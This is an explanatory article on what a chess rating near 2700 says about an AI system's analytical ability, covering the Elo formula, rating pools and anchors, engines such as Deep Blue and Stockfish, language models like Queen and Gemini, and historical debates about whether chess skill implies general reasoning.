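# What a 2700 chess rating says about an AI system

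## What a chess rating measures and which AI systems are near 2700

A chess rating estimates a player's strength from the results of past games. Most rating systems descend from one that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for American tournament players around 1960, and the numbers are named after him. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) publishes the official human ratings every month. According to Sjakknyheter's *Top 100 Chess Players*, FIDE keeps three lists. The oldest covers classical chess, in which a game can last for hours, and the other two cover faster games, rapid and blitz.

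In June 2026, 33 of 297,286 active players, or about one in 9,000, had a classical rating of 2700 or higher, according to ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players*, which reproduces FIDE's figures. Vladimir Fedoseev, the last of the 33, was rated exactly 2700. Chess.com's *Arjun Returns To Top 10 In June Rating List* (2026) gives matching numbers at the top of the list. By December the leader, Magnus Carlsen, had fallen to 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind him, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026).

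Titles are a coarser measure than ratings, and FIDE awards them for life. The three highest open titles are grandmaster, international master and FIDE master, which usually require ratings of 2500, 2400 and 2300. The first two also require strong results in qualifying tournaments. ChessStats lists 1,309 active grandmasters, 2,451 international masters and 5,012 FIDE masters. About one active grandmaster in forty is rated 2700 or higher.

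Computer programs have also been rated near 2700. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, had a rating of about 2700. In October 2026 Queen, a small language model (a network trained to continue text) with a chess program's network inside it, received an estimated rating of 2697. Inferring from such a rating that a program has a first-rate analytical mind assumes that the rating means the same thing for a program as for a person, and that playing at this level takes strong analytical ability.

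### The Elo formula

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 200 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91. At 1,000 points E is 0.997, so the weaker player should score about three points in a thousand games. Every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

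An expected score counts each draw as half a win, so it differs from the chance of winning. For a player with a 200-point rating advantage, the formula predicts 76 points from 100 games. The player could score those points with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, or with 76 wins and 24 losses, and the rating would be the same.

After each game the system compares the result with the prediction and moves the rating part of the way towards it:

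new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is the actual score and K, the K-factor, scales the rating change. FIDE varies K with a player's age, rating and experience, and uses 10 for elite players. A player rated 2700 who beats one rated 2500 therefore gains 10 × (1 − 0.76), or 2.4 points. The same player loses 2.6 points for a draw and 7.6 for a loss. A player whose rating is too low scores better than predicted and climbs until the predictions fit. ChessBase reports that Carlsen lost almost 20 points at a single event in Budapest, which means he scored nearly two points less than his rating predicted. FIDE (2026) reported with its September list that Alice Lee gained 23 points as runner-up in the Cairns Cup.

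The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the rating that would have predicted a player's score against known opponents, which is called a performance rating. World Chess' *Sindarov extends remarkable 2026 run with FIDE Circuit lead* (2026) gives Javokhir Sindarov a performance rating of 2908 at the 2026 Candidates, the tournament that chooses the world champion's challenger. He scored 10 points out of 14, or 71%, which corresponds to a lead of about 159 rating points over his opponents, so they must have averaged close to 2750.

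Developers rate AI systems in much the same way, by having a program play opponents of known strength and calculating the rating that would predict its score. A short series gives only a rough rating. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, who was rated just under 2800. That works out to a performance rating of about 2850, but an earlier version of the machine had lost to him the year before. The method also gives no finite rating to a player who loses every game, because no rating gap, however large, predicts a score of exactly zero.

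### Rating pools and anchors

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change its predictions. A rating of 2700 therefore indicates only how a player would fare against others in the same rating pool, meaning a set of players linked by games, directly or through common opponents. To set the level of the scale, someone has to choose an anchor, which is an opponent or a value fixed in advance.

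Ratings in separate pools can diverge even when the same people play in them. In June 2026, Yagiz Kaan Erdogmus was rated 2713 on FIDE's classical list, 2493 in rapid and 2546 in blitz. Peter Leko was rated higher in blitz (2738) than in classical (2676). These gaps partly reflect real differences between slow and fast chess, and partly how many games each player has in each pool.

Online chess sites have their own rating pools, with many more players. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), the paper that introduced Queen, gives median blitz ratings on Lichess, a free chess site, of 2730 for grandmasters, 2560 for international masters and 2470 for FIDE masters. A player rated 2730 on FIDE's classical list would have ranked about twentieth in the world last June. A 2700 rating therefore describes a typical grandmaster in Lichess blitz but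 an elite one on FIDE's classical list.

A chess program's rating depends on the ratings assigned to its opponents. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) rated small chess-playing language models through 600 games each against the engine Stockfish at six reduced skill levels. The levels had preset ratings, and each new model started at a default of 1500 with a wide margin of uncertainty. If the preset ratings are 100 points too high, the models' ratings are too, and more games against the same opponents would not reveal the error. Bhaskar and colleagues used eight engine opponents and tied their scale to Lichess ratings through networks whose strength on that site they already knew, so their figure of 2697 is a Lichess rating.

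### Three kinds of chess-playing system

Programs near or above 2700 choose their moves in different ways. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, lists three routes to strength at chess: analyse more moves, pick better moves to analyse, or judge each move more accurately. He writes that the average grandmaster looks at roughly as many moves as an amateur but picks the critical ones and judges them more accurately.

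**Search engines** take all three routes. An engine such as Stockfish builds a tree of the legal moves in a position, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. An evaluator, today a neural network, scores the positions where the tree stops. The engine carries these scores back to the current position, assuming that each side will choose its best move, and skips branches that cannot change the outcome. Each position it examines is called a node. Deep Blue examined over 200 million a second, and modern engines also examine millions. Carlini attributes 720 of the 1,335 points that engines have gained since 1996 to better programming and the rest to faster hardware.

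He puts a modern Stockfish at close to 3700. Ratings that high come from engine lists such as CCRL, which use only games between programs. Carlsen, at 2804, would expect to score about half a point in every 90 games against an opponent truly 900 points stronger, so games against humans could hardly determine such a rating.

An engine's rating also depends on how much it may search. Carlini adapted Stockfish to a 200 MHz desktop computer of the kind sold in 1996, and it reached 2846 with one second per move and 3180 with thirty. Bhaskar and colleagues limited the number of positions, or nodes, that Stockfish could search per move. On their Lichess-anchored scale, it was rated 1978 with 10 nodes, 2085 with 100, 2597 with 1,000 and 2838 with 3,000. Stockfish therefore passes 2700 on that scale somewhere between 1,000 and 3,000 nodes per move, far fewer than Deep Blue searched in one second.

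**Searchless networks** choose moves without building a search tree. Given the current position, the network estimates a probability for each legal move and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, then plays the most probable move. The best-known examples come from Leela Chess Zero, an open project whose networks normally work with search but can also play alone. Bhaskar and colleagues used one with 240 million parameters that reads the board as 64 squares. They describe its play without search as near-superhuman and place it above Queen, which means above 2697 on the Lichess-anchored scale. Strength depends on what the network learned to do. Maia, a family of networks built on Leela's software, learns to predict the moves that human players of a given level would make, and one of its stronger versions is rated 2037 on the same scale without search.

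**Language models** play chess by generating moves as text. Some are trained only on chess, such as the 50-million-parameter models that Frisoni and colleagues used, which read a game as a string of characters in standard notation and continue it with the next move. That move may be illegal, and under their rules one illegal move forfeits the game. General-purpose models receive the position or the moves so far as text, and recent ones can reason at length before they answer. Of the general-purpose models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 2201. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and GPT-5.6 Luna 1822. C1-4B, a chess-trained language model about the size of Queen, lost all 32 of its games, so its listed rating of 514 can only be a convention.

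| Player | How it chooses a move | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish on modern hardware | search | near 3700 | engine rating, from Carlini |
| Deep Blue | search | 2700 | historical estimate, from Carlini |
| Stockfish, 3,000 nodes per move | search | 2838 | anchored to Lichess |
| Leela network alone | searchless | above 2697 | anchored to Lichess |
| Queen | language model with a Leela network inside | 2697 | anchored to Lichess |
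| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general-purpose language model | 2201 | anchored to Lichess |
| Median grandmaster | human | 2730 | Lichess blitz |
| Magnus Carlsen, December 2026 | human | 2804 | FIDE classical |

The Lichess ratings can be compared with one another, allowing for small samples, but not directly with the other ratings in the column. The column therefore doesn't establish that the median grandmaster is stronger than Deep Blue, even though the grandmaster's rating is slightly higher.

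### Judging the moves instead of the results

Elo ratings depend only on game results. Another way to assess a player is to have a strong engine evaluate each move. Engines express the value of a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the best move would leave White 50 centipawns ahead and White plays one that leaves an advantage of 10, that move has a centipawn loss of 40. The average loss over a game or tournament measures accuracy without requiring a rated opponent, although the engine must be much stronger than the player.

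Raw centipawns distort the picture in lopsided positions, where a player can give away a good deal without endangering the result. Lichess therefore converts them into winning chances. Its formula, which Frisoni and colleagues use to decide games that run too long, is

winning chance (%) = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of 100 centipawns corresponds to a 59% chance of winning, and one of 500 to 86%. In a level position, a move has to lose about 110 centipawns to lower the winning chance by ten percentage points. When a player is 500 centipawns ahead, it has to lose about 180. Bhaskar and colleagues define a mistake as a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10%, based on Stockfish's evaluation.

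The language models tested rank in the same order by the quality of their moves as by their game results. On 1,000 ordinary positions from human play, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first choice avoided a mistake 89.0% of the time, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Among the best humans the two methods agree less well. ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* turn a move-by-move analysis of classical games into an Elo-style number. In November 2026 they gave Denis Lazavik an XPAR of 2857 and Caruana 2833, although Lazavik's ordinary rating was 2636 and Caruana's was 2784. The margins of error overlap, and a list sorted by move quality tends to favor players whose moves are better than their results. Still, the 148-point gap between their ordinary ratings did not appear in their XPARs.

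Accuracy also depends on the position and the opponent. Players have fewer chances to go wrong in quiet positions than in sharp ones, and they make more errors against strong opponents than against weak ones. A low centipawn loss also doesn't show whether the player found the moves by calculating, remembering similar positions, or copying an engine.

### Two senses of analytical ability

People who argue about what a 2700 rating shows often mean different things by "analytical". In the narrow sense, analytical ability is skill at working out the consequences of chess moves, such as seeing that if the knight takes, the queen recaptures and the back rank is then weak. In the general sense, it is the ability to reason well about many kinds of unfamiliar problems, including those in law, engineering and chess.

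Stockfish has analytical ability only in the narrow sense. No human can match it at evaluating chess positions, but it can do nothing else. Bhaskar and colleagues call such programs "silent experts" because they cannot explain a move in words. Two people who disagree about whether a high rating proves analytical ability may both be right about Stockfish, if one means the narrow sense and the other the general one.

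Chess ratings are harder to interpret for general-purpose language models, because the same network that plays chess also reasons about law and engineering. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 2201 might therefore be evidence about its abilities beyond chess, whereas Stockfish's 3700 cannot be.

People disagree even about the narrow sense, which can refer to a result, finding the move that a correct analysis would recommend, or to a process, following the lines that lead to that move. A chess engine that searches does both, since its search tree records the lines it followed. A Leela network playing without search finds grandmaster moves but doesn't explicitly examine any later positions.

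## The case that play at 2700 shows strong analytical ability

People who take a 2700 rating as a sign of strong analytical ability hold one of two views. The stronger view is that playing at this level requires analysis, whoever or whatever is playing, so Stockfish's moves are evidence of analytical ability just as Carlsen's are. The weaker view excludes chess engines and treats a high rating as evidence only when a general-purpose model reaches it, because nobody built such a model for chess and it must have drawn on abilities that it also uses elsewhere.

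### The strong version

The idea that skilful chess is a sign of thought is older than any program that played well. In *Programming a computer for playing chess* (1950), Claude Shannon wrote that one reason to work on the problem was that people generally think skilful play requires thought. If a machine played skilfully, he wrote, people would have to either accept that thinking can be mechanical or narrow their idea of what thinking is, and he did not choose between the two.

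Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first chess programs. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), they observed that chess involves no chance and is too complex for either player to understand fully, but can be analyzed well enough that each can hope to outthink the other. They concluded that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

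That conclusion made sense given how they expected the machine to work. No computer could examine every line of play, so they thought a strong program would have to see what matters in a position and look at a few promising moves, roughly as a strong player does. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade. By 1996 he acknowledged that he had not foreseen that brute force, rather than selectivity, would let computers match people, according to *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. Kasparov made a similar point in an essay for The New York Review of Books, writing that the founders of AI had dreamed of a machine that thought like a human player, but their successors got one that played like a machine.

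In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further than Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had expected a chess machine to teach people something about thought. He predicted that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and that one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside a system and survey it, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to a single game.

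Hofstadter gave up the forecast before a machine had won a match against the champion. In February 1996 Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the opening game of their first match, which Kasparov went on to win. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter told the New York Times. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a player could bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". *Why being stranded is so inspiring*, a Times Higher Education review of the book's anniversary edition, calls the forecast "completely wrong" and says Hofstadter considers in his new preface whether to update it. In a 2013 profile excerpted in Longreads' *The man who would teach machines to think*, he agreed that Deep Blue played very good chess but asked "so what?", since its play had taught nobody how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

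Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought that part of Hofstadter's reasoning survived. His *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* attributes Kasparov's 1996 victory over Deep Blue to Kasparov's ability to step back from the game, find the machine's weaknesses and exploit them. Deep Blue's win a year later removed that example. Davis had allowed for such a loss, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would remain far more creative and adaptable than one who cannot. But he thereby concedes most of what the strong version requires, because his position implies that a chess champion can lack general intelligence.

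Simon described human thought as a great capacity for recognition combined with selective search. Deep Blue discarded useless moves and had a sophisticated way of evaluating positions, so in his view it differed from a person only in the proportions of recognition and search. He was willing to call what it did thinking. Monroe Newborn, who developed one of the early chess programs, also argued that such machines think when they play, according to a 1997 Stanford University announcement.

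Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, called the machine "a little bit" intelligent, with tremendous knowledge of an incredibly narrow area. His evidence was that chess masters could read a log of its computations. He wrote that IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match because doing so would have been like bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants. McDermott also argued that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings, a comparison Hofstadter used to make the opposite point.

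Hofstadter and McDermott disagree partly about the word "thinking". For Hofstadter, it corresponds to flapping, which is one way of staying in the air, while for McDermott it corresponds to flying. The point about the logs, however, is factual. Deep Blue examined lines of play that a grandmaster could follow and check, so the strong version of the case is right about search engines within chess. It is harder to defend for a Leela network that plays without search, because it produces no lines to read.

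### The qualified version

Once programs made only for chess could beat everyone, researchers had less reason to measure progress in AI by chess. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) write in *ChessQA* that chess "has returned as a useful barometer" with the arrival of language models. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM CHESS* that engines are tailored to chess and cannot generalize, whereas a general reasoner should ideally excel at any complex reasoning task, whether in mathematics, coding or chess. General reasoning is therefore a more likely explanation for strong play by a general-purpose model than for strong play by an engine.

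How strongly a 2700 rating suggests analytical ability depends on what chess data the model saw in training. Wen and colleagues describe the supply of human chess data online as nearly infinite, and they consider it almost certain that language models have seen the standard chess notations. Even a model that wasn't built for chess may therefore have trained on an enormous amount of it.

Supporters answer that reading is not enough, because a model cannot look up the right move in most positions. Questions from fixed tests often end up in training data, and Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* (2025) says it can be hard to tell whether a model has solved a problem or remembered the answer. It gives this as a reason for using games, and announces Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where models play one another. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, cite an estimate of 10^47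 possible chess positions, which they say virtually eliminates the concern about memorized answers. A model can't store an answer for that many positions, but it can still rely partly on memory, because the same openings recur in thousands of games and new positions often resemble familiar ones.

Chess has clear rules, and nobody disputes the result of a game. Google contrasts this with tests in which people judge the answers. Those tests avoid memorization but depend on the judges' preferences. Chess engines can also check individual moves. Wen and colleagues use Stockfish's evaluations as the correct answers for judging positions, and they take their tactical problems from Lichess puzzles, each of which has a single best move.

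A game also requires a player to cope with long chains of consequences, since each move changes the problem the player faces next. In Kolasani and colleagues' set-up, the model starts every move in a fresh conversation. It can ask for the current board and a list of legal moves before submitting its choice. It sees no record of the game so far, but Kolasani and colleagues argue that it still has to plan, because its moves determine the positions it will face later.

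Liu and colleagues tested models in a "bullet" mode, where they had to give a move immediately, and a "standard" mode, where they had to reason in writing first. Nearly all models played poorly in bullet mode. Kolasani and colleagues found that only models trained to reason at length scored above 50% against an opponent that moved at random. Both results are what one would expect if written reasoning contributes to play, and they are the best evidence in these studies that chess results reflect reasoning and not just recall.

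Finally, testers can make the opponent stronger as models improve. Kolasani and colleagues used an engine, Komodo's Dragon 1, with 25 skill levels. The lowest corresponds to a Chess.com rating of about 250, and each further level adds about 125 points. By that estimate, a player rated 2700 on Chess.com would fall between levels 20 and 21, so the test has room for much stronger models than those they tried. In Game Arena, the models play each other. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called Game Arena "objective & evergreen" for that reason, in a post that Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) reproduces.

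These are good reasons to use chess as a test, but they don't show what the test measures. Google describes games as a robust signal of a model's "general problem-solving intelligence" and compares planning under pressure in a game to the thinking that science and business require. The announcement offers no data to support this analogy, but Liu and colleagues do. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, on chess reasoning and then by rewarding moves that Stockfish rated well. The model improved at coding, mathematics and logical reasoning as well as at chess. They conclude only that the skills "may transfer". The gains could also have come from practice at writing out careful reasoning, whatever the subject.

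Some supporters of chess as a test doubt that playing strength is enough. Wen and colleagues call chess an ideal testbed but regard move quality as too narrow a measure of understanding. Their benchmark has 3,500 questions, ranging from identifying legal moves to picking the comment that best describes a position. In 2026 Game Arena added poker and the social deduction game Werewolf. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explained that real-world decisions, unlike those in chess, rarely rest on complete information.

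The qualified version also lacks a clear example at 2700. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro was 496 points below Queen, which corresponds to an expected score of about five points from 100 games against it. Queen doesn't qualify because it contains a Leela network. The gap was wider in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 reached only 758 on the Chess.com-based scale that Kolasani and colleagues used.

They concluded that models had failed to transfer their strong reasoning in other fields to chess. But if a model can be good at mathematics and code and bad at chess, chess may depend on something those fields don't. A later model could then reach 2700 by acquiring that skill, without becoming a better reasoner in general.

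### The inference from human players

Both versions start from what people already believe about strong human players. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the inference is:

1. People rated 2700 analyse chess positions very well.
2. This system plays like them.
3. Therefore this system analyses chess positions very well.

*How hard is chess*, a Time essay on Deep Blue, presents a broader form of the argument. No human could beat the world champion in even one game without significant intelligence, so it seems Deep Blue must be a thinking computer. The essay then rejects this conclusion and says Deep Blue has no more of a mind than a flowerpot.

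The weak point is the phrase "plays like them", which can mean that the system scores as they do or that it finds its moves as they do. A rating is evidence only about scores. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (1996), Kasparov looked beyond scores and described a move from his first game against Deep Blue, in which the machine offered him a pawn. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move" and his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. He might have played it himself, on instinct, because he saw no forced way to win the pawn back. A machine that examines millions of positions a second could play the same move because it had found a forced way to win the pawn back.

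Kelly writes that language models, like people, use pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow down the options rather than calculating by brute force. He cites the models' written thoughts, which refer to pawn structure and king safety. If he is right, the comparison with human players is closer, but the case for strong analytical ability is weaker. Recognizing a pattern is different from working out what follows from a move, though human grandmasters do both.

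When a system only scores like a 2700 player, concluding that it has strong analytical ability requires another assumption. The strong version of the argument assumes that only analysis can produce such scores, while the qualified version assumes this only for models not specially equipped for chess. A conclusion about general analytical ability also requires assuming that analysing chess well goes with reasoning well about other things. Each assumption could fail while the others hold, so later sections test them separately.

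| Premise or assumption | What would undermine it | Section |
|---|---|---|
| People rated 2700 analyse very well | 2700 now stands for weaker play than it once did | Whether human ratings have inflated |
| The system scores as they do | Its rating comes from a different scale | Whether an engine's 2700 equals a human 2700 |
| The system scores as they do | Its rating depends on the choice of opponents, the rules or too few games | How language models are rated at chess |
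| The system has no special equipment for chess | Its strength comes from a chess engine's network | The Queen model: what a rating of 2697 consists of |
| The system finds its moves as they do | It recognizes patterns where people calculate | Whether the moves come from calculation or from familiar patterns |
| Only strong analysis produces such scores | A narrow program reaches the same level by other means | The case that it shows skill at chess and little else |
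| Analysing chess well goes with reasoning well elsewhere | Skill at chess has little connection with other abilities | Whether chess skill goes with other abilities |

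## The case that it shows skill at chess and little else

The opposing view is that a 2700 rating alone is no evidence of ability outside chess, because the first programs to reach that level could do nothing else. Deep Blue and Stockfish both reached 2700 or higher without being able to translate a sentence or add up a bill.

One such program is enough to make the point, however it chooses its moves and whether or not its search counts as thinking. In the New York Times report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, the philosopher John Searle compared chess machines to pocket calculators, which beat people at arithmetic without anyone finding it important. He also called chess mathematically trivial, because the players can see everything on the board and every position has an optimal move. That part of his argument is weaker, since in most positions nobody can prove which move is optimal. Regan's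 *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes tables of perfect play that cover only positions with seven pieces or fewer and take up 140 terabytes. A game starts with 32 pieces, so engines have to estimate, as people do.

### Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue played two six-game matches against Kasparov. In Philadelphia in February 1996, it won the first game but lost the match 4–2. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the team then improved the computer's endgame databases and evaluation function, hired more grandmasters as advisers and developed ways to disguise its strategy. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3.5–2.5.

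Deep Blue combined 30 general-purpose processors with 480 chips that could only play chess. Each chip generated moves, searched and scored positions. According to a presentation at Hot Chips, a conference for processor designers, the design goals were to put every evaluation term from chess books on the chip and to add terms to deal with every known weakness of chess computers. Deep Blue's chess knowledge therefore came from people, who wrote it in by hand. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of its builders, attribute its success to the chips, massive parallelism, search extensions that follow some lines further than others, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

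At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, a typical allowance for one tournament move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) means examining about 35^*d* positions. Searching them all, Deep Blue would not quite have reached seven plies. It used alpha-beta search, which ignores the remaining replies to a move once one reply shows that the move is worse than another already examined. At best, this reduces the number of positions to its square root, or about 6^*d*. Thirty-six billion positions would then be enough for 13 plies, since 6^13 is about 13 billion and 6^14 about 78 billion.

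Twelve games against Kasparov are too few to determine Deep Blue's rating. Regan cites a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that lists Deep Blue with a 13-ply search and a rating of 2700 to 2750. Regan's own method, which judges the moves with a strong engine, gives 2915 ± 200 for the 1996 match and 2850 ± 190 for 1997. By the same method, Kasparov played at only 2610 and 2585, well below his official rating, with even wider margins of error. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that beating Kasparov in one match did not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating. It dates the crossing to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers.

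Experts had disagreed about whether more computation could get a machine this far. In 1990 a group led by Hans Berliner concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not bring a machine to world-championship level in the foreseeable future. Hsu and his colleagues projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 plies, with extensions to beyond 30. Regan places Deep Blue between the two forecasts. Deep Blue had more chess knowledge than its predecessors as well as more speed, so its success doesn't show that speed alone would have been enough.

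IBM's website said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997) objected in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that AI researchers had developed evaluation functions and alpha-beta search in the 1950s, largely for problems like chess. He accepted that IBM was correct if AI meant simulating human intelligence. Kasparov later wrote in The New York Review of Books that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, and credited the achievement to the people who built it.

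### McCarthy's complaint

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that pursuing strong play had damaged chess as a research subject. He liked to quote the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod, who called chess the Drosophila of AI. Drosophila is the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. It is cheap to feed and breeds in two weeks. It has no practical value itself, and researchers study it to learn about other organisms.

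By this standard, computer chess had failed. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, a talk he later expanded into the chapter "Chess as the Drosophila of AI", divided the field into sportsmen and businessmen, neither of whom had much reason to publish how their programs worked. In *AI as Sport*, a review published a month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) imagined that geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. The geneticists would have learned something, he wrote, but would mainly have "very fast fruit flies".

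He named three methods that people use in chess and that programs would need for harder problems. People consider only promising moves, rule out a move because it resembles one that failed in a similar position, and divide the board into regions, analysing each before considering how they interact. Early programs used the first two methods, but their successors dropped them because examining every move worked better. To show the drawback, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while programs could no longer search deeply because there would be so many more moves.

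McCarthy's 1989 talk describes an endgame in which most of the pawns are blocked. White wins by walking the king around the pawns and capturing one of them. Black's king has to stay on one of eight squares to stop another pawn from becoming a queen, so a person can ignore the order of Black's moves and plan only White's route. The capture takes at most ten moves. It would take 14 if White's king started further away, but the problem would be no harder for a person. Programs at that year's world computer championship also found the answer, in three to twenty seconds, but by searching the individual moves.

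McCarthy described such programs as "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding" (reprinted in Boylston Chess Club, 2004). If he was right, a chess rating is a poor measure of progress in AI, because developers raised it by discarding the methods that would have been useful elsewhere. He also believed that programs could play at champion level with far less computation than Deep Blue used. To encourage such efficiency, he proposed a tournament with one second per move on computers of the same design.

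### Carlini's Pentium Pro experiment

In November 2026 Carlini published a test much like the one McCarthy proposed. He bought a used desktop computer with 64 megabytes of memory and a 200 MHz Pentium Pro processor, which Intel released in November 1995. The computer would have cost four or five thousand dollars new, while IBM spent several million on Deep Blue. Language models wrote the software at his direction, adapting Stockfish to the computer's 32-bit arithmetic and small memory and then tuning it for speed. Carlini also used Crafty, a competitive engine from 1996, in its original form and with modern methods added.

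| Program | Computer | 1 second per move | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 | – |
| Crafty, 1996 version | modern desktop | 2614 ± 97 | – | – |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 | – |
| Stockfish, simple port | Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 | – |
| Stockfish, tuned port | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 | 3180 ± 80 |

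A 1996 desktop computer running modern software therefore passes 2700 at one second per move. The table also shows how Carlini divided the total gain of 1,335 points since 1996 between software and hardware. Adding modern methods to Crafty on the Pentium Pro gained about 720 points, and moving the old Crafty to a modern computer gained about 615.

His conclusion that software contributed the larger share depends on the roughly 100-point gap between 2718 and 2614, which is within the combined margin of error. A direct match of 100 games gives firmer evidence. A modern engine on the Pentium Pro won 78, drew 17 and lost 5 against the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware, and that 86.5% score corresponds to a lead of about 320 points.

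Carlini could not play enough games at classical speed, so he extrapolated. He assumed about six minutes per move, including thinking time during the opponent's turn, and a gain of 70 points each time the thinking time tripled. Going from 30 seconds to six minutes is about 2.3 triplings, which gave him an estimate of 3350. He lowered this to 3300 to allow for diminishing returns. Each tripling between 1 and 10 seconds had been worth about 125 points, but the one from 10 to 30 seconds was worth only 71. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the engine would reach roughly 3250. Either estimate is at least 450 points above Kasparov's rating, provided the two ratings are on the same scale, which the next section examines.

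Others had found much the same by simulation. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) limited how many positions Stockfish 8, an older version, could search to match the speeds of old computers, and estimates that the engine would reach 2850 at tournament speed on a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the same engine at about 3000 on a 300 MHz computer from 1997. Regan lists a real example, a 2009 tournament in which Pocket Fritz, a program for phones, scored 9.5 out of 10. The quality of its moves corresponded to a rating of 2905 ± 165, about the same as Deep Blue's in its matches.

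Late move reductions, a modern method that Carlini added to Crafty, show how software can replace speed. The engine searches the moves that looked best in the previous round to full depth and the rest less deeply. Regan explains that each further ply can then multiply the number of positions searched by less than two, instead of about six. An engine searching a million positions would reach about 20 plies along the main lines, compared with fewer than eight before. However, it may overlook a good move that at first looks bad.

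McCarthy was therefore right that champion-level play needs far less computation than Deep Blue used, though the methods that reduced the computation were only partly the ones he wanted. Late move reductions resemble the way a person concentrates on promising moves, but modern engines still score the board as a whole and examine huge numbers of moves one by one.

The Pentium Pro also did only part of the work. Its programs scored positions with a neural network, and *Measuring hardware overhang* points out that creating such a network takes orders of magnitude more computation than running it. Programmers took three decades to find the methods. Once other people and machines have done all this, a machine needs little computation to play at 2700, so the rating reflects the accumulated method more than the computer that applies it.

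### Positions that strong engines misjudge

A program can even be far stronger than any human at chess and still misjudge a position that a beginner would judge correctly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. Black can refuse every capture and move the king back and forth, so the game is an obvious draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White. Its evaluation becomes correct only when the game gets close enough to the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

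Chess players call this kind of defensive position a fortress. The engine has trouble with it because fifty moves by each side is 100 plies, much further than an engine usually searches. Wherever the search stops, White still has the extra pieces, so the evaluator reports a large advantage. A person can ask whether White can ever break through and answer without counting moves, much as in McCarthy's endgame.

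Such positions also occur in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela built a fortress from a losing position and drew against Stockfish. Stockfish scored one position as +7, or seven pawns ahead, after searching 11 billion nodes, and its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that +3 means a more than 99% chance of winning, while the Lichess formula gives 75%. This difference is to be expected, because engines rarely lose an advantage and Lichess fitted its formula to human games.

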